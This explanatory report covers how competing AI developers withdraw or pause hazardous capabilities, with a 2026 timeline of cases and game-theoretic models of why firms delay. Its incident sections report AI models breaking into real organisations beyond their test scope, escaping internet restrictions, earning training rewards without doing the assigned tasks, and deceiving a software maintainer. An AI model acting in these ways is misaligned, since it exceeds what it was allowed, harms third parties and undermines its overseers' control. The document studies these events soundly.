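# Coordinated withdrawal of a hazardous AI capability: why competing developers delay and what would make them act together

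## What does it mean for AI developers to withdraw a capability together?

In a coordinated withdrawal, several competing developers remove a dangerous AI capability together. Each developer may sell access to the capability or use it only internally, and they may remove it because of an agreement, a government order or one firm copying another. Coordinated withdrawal is needed when there is a *shared hazard*, which is a danger from a capability, method or flaw present at several developers at once. Cybersecurity was a clear example in 2026, because by then more than one company's models could find and exploit software weaknesses.

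On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, as Siddiqui reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026). The government issued the order because a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, let users scan code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had it too.

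Anthropic had a commercial motive for that argument, so it is not strong evidence on its own. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the two companies' models have overlapping attack skills. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 3 of 10. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The result is evidence that both companies' models can carry out such an attack, but the network had no active defenders, so it is little evidence of how they would perform against a well-guarded target.

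An attacker who loses access to one company's model can try another's. Suppose a share *s* of attackers use the firm that withdraws, a fraction *m* of them move to a remaining firm, and the substitute has quality *q* relative to the model they lost. The withdrawal then removes *s*(1 − *mq*) of the danger. If two firms split the attackers equally, nine in ten displaced attackers move, and the substitute is just as good, the first withdrawal removes 5% of the danger and the second removes the other 95%. If the substitute is half as good, the first withdrawal removes 27.5%.

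These inputs are illustrative, and ten attempts per model are too few to determine *q*. As for *m*, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can restrict a model already in use, argues that a shutdown may send customers to competitors but does not measure how many would leave.

### What each response removes

Developers and journalists use "pause", "pull" and "roll back" loosely, but some of the steps these words describe leave the dangerous capability in full use.

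| Response | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Access to a capability that users or internal staff already have | Copies and outputs outside the firm, and rivals' versions |
| Rollback (a withdrawal that puts an earlier version back in service) | Access to the newer version | Whatever the earlier version could already do |
| Restricted access | Access for everyone except approved customers | The capability itself, for those customers and for staff |
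| Pause | Training, testing or release, for a time | Every system already in use |
| Disclosure | The ignorance of rivals, authorities or the public about the hazard | The capability and all access to it |

Anthropic's June shutdown was a withdrawal, but within two weeks it had become restricted access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September was a pause, and Anthropic's October account of Mythos 5's attempts to deceive a software maintainer was a disclosure; both events appear in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). "Recall" is a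 legal term whose meaning depends on the statute.

### The technical means

A company that serves its models through an interface it controls can cut a capability in many ways. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list 20, from blocking one user to destroying the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. In documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, Ansari found commercial versions of all seven enforcement mechanisms, including access control, output filters, limits on tools and an off-switch. Missing technology therefore rarely stops a developer that wants to withdraw a capability. The developer does have to be willing, because Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

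The most familiar remedy is to serve an earlier version, which helps only if that version lacked the capability. Where that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues list removing older versions as an option. Switching back can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback in a simulation of robots whose skills came as replaceable software modules. When a newly activated module drifted from its expected behaviour, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. That rate does not carry over to chatbots, which have no half-finished physical task to recover from, but the result supports the paper's precaution of checking before every upgrade that rollback still works.

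If developers disable a model's tools, such as web browsing and code execution, the model cannot carry out an attack by itself, but it still has the knowledge to write out the steps for a person to follow.

Filters are programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones. They are an attractive first step because they spare legitimate users, but skilled users get around them. Ansari scored output filtering against 12 kinds of adversary, distinguished by resources and role (developer, deployer, user or person retraining the model). Filtering was adequate against 2, partly effective against 5 and inadequate against 5.

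Closing the interface shuts out good and bad users alike and can break the products customers have built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer agree in advance on a list of customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, who would keep access in an emergency. However, an attacker may still gain access by breaking into an approved customer's account.

After a developer closes the interface, its staff can still run the model on the company's servers. The June order partly restricted this internal use, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To end internal use, a company can cut power to the machines, delete the model, or bar its use until independent reviewers approve its return. This step is the hardest for a rival to confirm because outsiders can't readily see whether a company's researchers have stopped using the model, while any customer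 would notice a closed interface at once.

### What no developer can take back

All these methods require the developer to control the model. Developers permanently give up that control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model on a private machine and remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skill by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks.

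If that gap holds, closed developers who withdraw a new capability together gain some months before anyone can download a model that has it. The gap may not hold, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. One newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it significantly below the frontier shortly before the planned release of its weights.

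Copies on other companies' machines pose a milder version of the problem. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon and Anthropic's Lord Booth Smith told a British parliamentary committee that their firms would act on credible evidence of danger from the security services or AISI. Duff Gordon spoke of halting deployment or training, and Booth Smith of taking the model off the market. Both added that their firms do not fully control models that run on other companies' infrastructure. A contract may oblige the host to switch the model off, but the developer then depends on how quickly the host acts. Developers have even less control over outputs, since an attack program that a user has already saved will still work after the model is withdrawn.

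Knowledge of a method spreads in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model, sometimes long after release, for example by connecting it to tools or automating its prompts. They also imagine users of a leaked model developing attacks that defeat the filters of a second company's stronger model. People would still know the attack after the second company closed its interface, and in the scenario the industry has to hold emergency meetings on whether other companies must withdraw their models too.

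### One rollback, timed

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long a withdrawal takes when no rival's behaviour affects it. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to the night of 29 April.

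On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with enough detail to divide the delay into three parts.

- *Time to detect.* The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That makes about three days from the first affected users.
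- *Time to decide.* Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began the full rollback. The decision took a day at most.
- *Time to take effect.* The rollback needed around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back overnight and paying users were to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

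The whole episode lasted about five days, but the line between detecting the problem and deciding what to do is less clear than the dates suggest. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and trial users liked the update, so it went ahead. If the testers' unease counts as detection, OpenAI had detected the problem before the launch, and the days up to Sunday were time to decide. A firm can use the same ambiguity to pass off a slow decision as slow detection.

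OpenAI's five-day withdrawal was also a favourable case. ChatGPT had run on the earlier version until a few days before, so OpenAI had a working replacement, and few customers could have come to depend on the update. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two older shutdowns. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica in three days, before many users depended on either. More importantly, the harm fell on ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI could end it without anyone else's help, so it had no reason for *strategic delay*, the time a firm lets pass after learning of a hazard because of what it expects others to do. Strategic delay is part of the time to decide, and it can be longer when the hazard is shared.

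### Leaving together

Several firms can withdraw a capability at the same time, one after another, or on a date fixed in advance. In a simultaneous withdrawal, the danger ends when the slowest firm has finished. In a sequential withdrawal, each firm after the first waits until it sees the previous one stop. This adds an *observation lag*, the time between one firm stopping and its rivals learning of it. If three firms each need one day to decide and one day for the withdrawal to take effect, and the observation lag is seven days, a simultaneous withdrawal takes two days, while a sequential one finishes on day 20.

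Something like a sequential exit may have taken place in China in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest one, months after American companies had begun to restrict their own models. However, China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on such tools the month before, so the firms may have been responding to the ministry rather than to one another. They also left older models available for download, which falls short of withdrawal.

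If firms agree to withdraw a capability on a fixed date, they do not need to watch each other before they act. Single companies retire ordinary products this way. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals testing platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later, according to Ansari. The drawback for a dangerous capability is that the danger continues until the date arrives.

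The risk from that wait depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the harm occurs if it has not occurred yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a day, the chance of harm is about 2% over the 2 days of the simultaneous exit above and about 18% over the 20 days of the sequential one.

Two firms can both want a hazardous capability gone and still have good reason to keep offering it, as long as each expects the other to do so. Suppose each firm scores the outcomes as 3 if both withdraw the capability, 1 if both keep it, and 0 if only one withdraws it, because then legitimate users lose a provider while attackers move to the other firm. The firms have a *common interest*, meaning that they rank all the outcomes the same way, with joint withdrawal first. Joint withdrawal is also an *equilibrium*, a set of plans from which no firm gains by changing its own plan alone, since a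 firm that kept the capability would drop from 3 to 0. But both firms keeping it is an equilibrium too, since a firm that withdrew alone would drop from 1 to 0.

Now suppose a firm that stays in alone picks up the other firm's customers and scores 4. The extra score is a *private gain*, a benefit a firm gets from staying in longer that its rivals do not share. Joint exit is then no longer an equilibrium, because either firm can raise its score from 3 to 4 by staying in.

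In the first of these two games, the firms hold back because they doubt each other, and they may still do so even if each privately knows of the hazard. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If a regulator warns two firms in separate letters, each knows of the hazard but may wonder whether the other has heard. Warning them together in the same room lets each firm know that the other has heard too.

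## How have AI developers stopped, withdrawn and disclosed so far?

The best-known case of rival technology companies pulling back from the same AI product came in June 2020, when three of them announced limits on facial recognition within four days. The announcements came amid nationwide US protests against racism in policing, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Washington Post that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law on it grounded in human rights.

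The three firms gave up different things. IBM left the general market, but CNBC reported at the time that the business had brought in little revenue. Amazon gave up police customers but kept serving groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft gave up only future sales, since Smith said it had no US police departments as customers.

Congress passed no law in the year Amazon had allowed for one, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice. But IBM's and Amazon's promises had limits. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would include face matching. IBM said the platform was not a general-purpose product. In January 2024 FedScoop found that a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that was starting to use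 Amazon's Rekognition. Clearview AI, a specialist firm, kept selling face searches to police throughout, so a department that lost one supplier could turn to another.

No evidence has emerged that the three companies agreed on any of this beforehand. The order of events suggests that each found it harder to stay silent once another had spoken. But all three were also reading the same news, and four days is too short a time to tell whether they were responding to each other or to the news.

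### The cases by date

The cases from 2026 are more numerous, and most are pauses or disclosures. Dates in the table are from 2026 unless another year is shown. A blank cell means the published accounts give no date or mention no response by a rival.

| Event | Firm knew | Firm acted | Firm told others | Did rivals move too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit facial recognition | | 8, 10 and 11 June 2020 | Same days | Yes, three firms in four days |
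| Anthropic discards three days of a model's training | February | February | 31 August | |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Spring | April, for about a month | 31 August | |
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | June, on a US order of 12 June | When customers lost access | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, under the same government |
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Anthropic began a review on 23 July |
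| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July (victims), 30 July (public) | Meta disclosed six days later |
| Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK government test | | | 4 August, through AISI | |
| Meta's Muse breaches a company | | | 5 August | |
| OpenAI pauses some training | | For two weeks before 18 August | 18 August | Anthropic, that same summer |
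| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | | After the July incidents, for several weeks | 31 August | OpenAI, that same summer |
| Anthropic finds a fourth breach | | | By 10 September | |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | | | 18 September | |
| Australian Medicare case | | | | |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | |
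| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | | | 28 September | |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident | November | 30 November | OpenAI proposed shared limits within hours |

### A withdrawal by government order

The clearest withdrawal of the year was the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which the US government ordered in June because of a jailbreak. A PBS video titled "Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive" is presumably about the same order.

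The suspension ended in stages, beginning with the limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. The date of Fable 5's return is less clear, but by 31 August Anthropic was again describing it as a model that ordinary customers use (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

This is also the only case in the table where someone with authority over two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted both at about the same time. The government coordinated the restrictions, so the case is weak evidence of what either firm would have done on its own.

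### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers measure a model's hacking skill by letting it attack made-up targets in a closed practice network. During such tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations.

OpenAI's case came out first because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It told the public the next day. That was fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and would probably keep looking for the culprit.

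Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. It sent notice to the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

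The earliest breach went undetected for about three months, and publication came six days after discovery. Anthropic had records of these tests but generally checked only a sample of them afterwards. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it started checking the rest two days later. This is the firmest causal link between two rivals' actions in 2026, because Anthropic itself named the disclosure as the cause.

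Meta followed with its own announcement on 5 August. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes Meta's breach to a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security start-up. Irregular had also supplied the test environments in all three of Anthropic's July cases. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, nine days before Meta's announcement, and Irregular opened its own investigation. It's quite possible that Irregular then alerted Meta, although neither Anthropic nor KTVU reports this.

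The evidence links the contractor Irregular only to the Anthropic and Meta cases. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed, AISI ran the UK test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, and KTVU names no contractor in Google's case. Two of the four companies with breaches therefore shared a supplier, and in both cases a faulty setup had left internet access open, so these were not four independent failures. A contractor that works for several developers may also learn of a shared hazard before any of them does.

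Google was the slowest to disclose. It reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. The disclosure came between 110 and 140 days after the breaches, and 50 days after Anthropic had publicly urged other laboratories to check their own tests. The most important date, when Google learned of the breaches, is missing. Google was slow to detect them if it found them in September, but if it found them in May, it kept quiet for months and might have continued to do so if a reporter had not asked.

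Other cases are less well documented. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission. KTVU also lists an attempt on a Canadian government website, which the research group Transluce reported on 28 September. Transluce thought it resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. Even less is documented about the Australian Medicare case. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) relays a Euronews report that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had between them broken into government websites in the United States and Australia, but it gives no dates and does not separate the two firms' cases.

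A quick disclosure can also be wrong about the cause. In a post on 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It also listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents, most of which reflected well on Anthropic. By 31 August it had added two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a September follow-up, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. A rival that read only the July post could reasonably have concluded that it needed to inspect its test networks but could leave its models alone.

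### The pauses of the summer

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work after the July incidents. OpenAI described its pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it halted research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August and started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026).

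Separately, OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. It tightened the rules for any work with Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new rules.

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI cited "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million, which excludes whatever the company lost by delaying training.

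Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The evaluations and most of the training had resumed by then. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also discussed it alongside OpenAI's pause.

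Each firm announced its training pause only when the pause was over or nearly over, so the observation lag was about as long as the pause. A firm that would pause only if its rival did would have learned of the rival's pause too late, unless it had private information. Since both firms paused anyway, neither can have been waiting for a public announcement by the other. Their pauses look like separate responses to the same events in July.

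Each firm also had good reason to act alone. When a firm's own models break into other companies, that firm alone faces the victims, the press and possibly the courts, whatever its rivals do. In that respect these pauses resemble OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o more than the withdrawal of a capability that several firms sell. They aren't evidence that firms act without waiting for each other when they share both the danger and the blame.

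The August post also revealed two earlier interruptions. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning during training to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, and it restarted training from a version saved three days earlier. Anthropic calls this a rollback, but no system in service changed. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty during that time. Rivals' behaviour seems to have played no part in either decision. Outsiders learned of the February restart about six months later, which suggests that other companies may have had similar episodes that never came out.

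### OpenAI's two stops in September

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both reports may be right, since a company that has just disclosed incidents has more reason to react strongly to another. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

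A few days later, on 28 September, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision covered only OpenAI's own product and was based on its own tests. Nobody lost access, because the model had not yet been released and the earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available.

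Rivals do not appear to have joined either stop, and Google's releases that autumn suggest that it did not slow down.

### Promises to stop if others stop

The heads of these companies had been saying for months that they would slow down under the right conditions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a panel with Hassabis there that he too would prefer slower progress, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He thought that he and Hassabis could work it out if only the two of them were involved.

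Such conditional promises carry little information. In both games at the end of the previous section, a firm does better if both withdraw than if both stay, so it can sincerely say it wants everyone to stop. This is true even in the game with a private gain, where the firm would break the agreement as soon as the other firm had left.

On 12 September the condition briefly seemed achievable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face breach, which he urged every developer to treat as if it had happened to them. He published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman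 of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called its direction correct at 7 p.m.

Four rivals agreed in nine hours, but only on a direction. Anthropic immediately committed to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and ANI reported that Altman pledged to match it. The other two steps were coordination among companies and among governments. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He also limited any slowdown to the size of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that night by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was an attempt at regulatory capture.

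The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after the essay, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These releases broke no promise, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But they make it hard to find any effect of the September agreement on which models the public could use.

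METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### 30 November

The next round of statements came eleven weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation, arguing that voluntary steps would not bind every company. He also wrote that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not far enough along by January.

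IANS reported that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects.

Amodei considered the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of any lead it had. The real loss is probably less, since smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay was a pause and did not involve withdrawing anything.

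A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers showing that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) highlights the complaint that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI said that its September pause had carried a "real competitive cost".

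The two companies seem to have developed their positions separately, though they published them on the same day and may have known of each other's plans. The date was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which gave everyone the same occasion to speak. OpenAI's proposal built on an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Their proposals also differed. Amodei wanted Congress to give an agency the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI, as UA.News points out, did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

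Hassabis spoke that day too, supporting a global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, there had been no new laws or real enforcement since September, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Why the record says little about motive

None of these cases shows competing AI developers agreeing to stop something at the same time and then doing it. This might be because firms wait for one another, but it might equally be because they disagreed about the danger, feared antitrust law, or had not yet seen a capability that alarmed all of them enough. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each firm learned of a hazard and what it then expected its rivals to do. The table's "firm knew" column has many blanks, and the firms have published almost nothing about their expectations,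 apart from OpenAI's remark on 30 November.

Most of the available dates come from the firms themselves. A company that found a breach in May can publish the same statement as one that found it in September, and both will prefer the later date. Companies also choose which pauses to mention. Anthropic's February restart came to light in a post that partly defended the company's safety record. A firm that considered a pause and decided against it would have no reason to say so.

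Developers can also gain from acting early, so an early move is not necessarily a sacrifice. Amodei wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, eleven days after its stock market debut. One day's price cannot show that investors were rewarding the delay, but it gives no sign that they punished the company.

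thezvi, who follows Anthropic closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. Its shutdown of Fable 5 was plainly forced. Amodei's word is the only evidence that no incident caused the six-week delay, and the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are better placed than any outsider to check this.

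## Why does a firm wait when waiting pays?

Game theory can show how long AI firms would wait for each other, whether or not they have been doing so. In two well-studied models, firms delay for private gain. A *war of attrition* rewards the firm that leaves last. In a *clock game*, a firm gains by leaving as late as it can, but before too many others do. Neither model fits firms whose payoffs are always identical, because no firm has a private gain to wait for.

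### The war of attrition

Suppose two firms sell the same hazardous capability. While both keep selling, each loses *c* a day, because security, lawyers and political trouble cost more than the capability earns. The contest ends when one firm leaves. The firm that leaves second ends up better off by *v* than the first, for example because it takes over some of the first firm's customers.

The two firms cannot both plan to leave on the same known day. If both meant to leave on day 10, either one could wait a moment longer, lose almost nothing by it and collect *v*. So in an equilibrium where both follow the same plan, neither can know when the other will leave. Each leaves at random, at a rate *h*, which is the chance per day that it leaves if it has not already left.

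Holding out for a short time *dt* costs a firm *c* × *dt*. With probability *h* × *dt*, the rival gives up in that time and the firm wins *v*. The firm should stay if *hv* is greater than *c* and leave immediately if it is less. It is willing to leave the choice to chance only if *hv* = *c*, so *h* = *c*/*v*.

With a daily cost of 2 and a prize of 60, each firm concedes at a rate of 1/30 a day. Either may go first, so the rates add up to 1/15, and the first exit comes after 15 days on average. Half of the standoffs end within about 10 days, but roughly one in seven lasts more than 30. At a hazard rate of 1% a day, in about 13% of cases the harm occurs before either firm leaves. It can also occur after the first exit, because the second firm may still be selling.

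On average, the standoff costs the firms as much as the prize is worth. Each has an even chance of winning 60, worth 30 on average, and each pays 2 a day for an average of 15 days, which is also 30. They would do better to toss a coin on the first day and have the loser leave. The loser would have a reason to keep its word as long as it believed that the winner would never leave. In this model, the firms therefore delay because neither knows which of them will leave first.

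When the firms differ only in daily cost, the model oddly implies that the lower-cost firm is more likely to leave first. Each firm's rate of conceding has to make its rival indifferent between waiting and conceding, so it depends on the rival's cost and prize. If firm A's daily cost doubles to 4, A still concedes at 1/30 a day, while B's rate doubles to 1/15. The first exit then comes after 10 days on average, and in two cases out of three it is B that leaves. That is hard to believe of real companies, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) also remarked on how little experimental work there had been on wars of attrition.

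### Riding a bubble

The clock game grew out of a puzzle in finance about why professional investors hold shares they know are overpriced. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) answered it with a model in which each investor hopes to sell just before the crash.

In the model, a share price grows at a rate *g*, higher than the risk-free interest rate *r*. Up to a random date *t*₀, real improvements in the business justify the growth. After that date, only the enthusiasm of less sophisticated traders keeps the price rising. Professional traders notice this one after another over a period of length *η* (eta), and none knows whether she noticed early or late. The bubble bursts once a fraction *κ* (kappa) of the professionals have sold, or at a final date if fewer than that have sold by then. Those who sell before the burst get the high price.

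A professional who waits one more day earns the extra growth, *g* − *r*, but risks losing the inflated part of the price. She stays in while the daily chance of a crash, multiplied by the share of the price that would be lost, is below *g* − *r*, and sells when the two are equal.

This delay is possible because the professionals lack common knowledge of the bubble. If they had it, everyone would want to sell the day before the bubble's last possible day, then the day before that, and so on back to the start, so no one would delay. In the model, a fraction *κ* of the professionals know of the bubble by *t*₀ + *ηκ*, but it takes until *t*₀ + 2*ηκ* for a fraction *κ* to know that a fraction *κ* know. Each further layer of knowledge takes another *ηκ*, and the bubble bursts before the layers are complete. If the news reaches the professionals slowly enough, their selling never bursts the bubble,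 and it lasts until its final date.

Public news can make traders sell sooner even if it contains no information about the share's value, because it gives everyone who sees it a moment at which to sell together. But if too few sell, the bubble survives. The sellers then infer that fewer people had noticed it than they thought, and they buy back in. Dates that everyone could foresee make no difference to the delay.

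Abreu and Brunnermeier also describe two real fund managers in the internet boom of the late 1990s. The head of the Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares, and the fund closed because its returns could not keep up. Stanley Druckenmiller of the Quantum Fund bought them and stayed too long because, he said, the fund thought the boom would last a little longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

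### The clock game

Abreu and Brunnermeier assumed infinitely many tiny traders. Brunnermeier and Morgan assumed a small number of players instead, which fits an industry of a few large firms better and made it possible to test the model in a laboratory.

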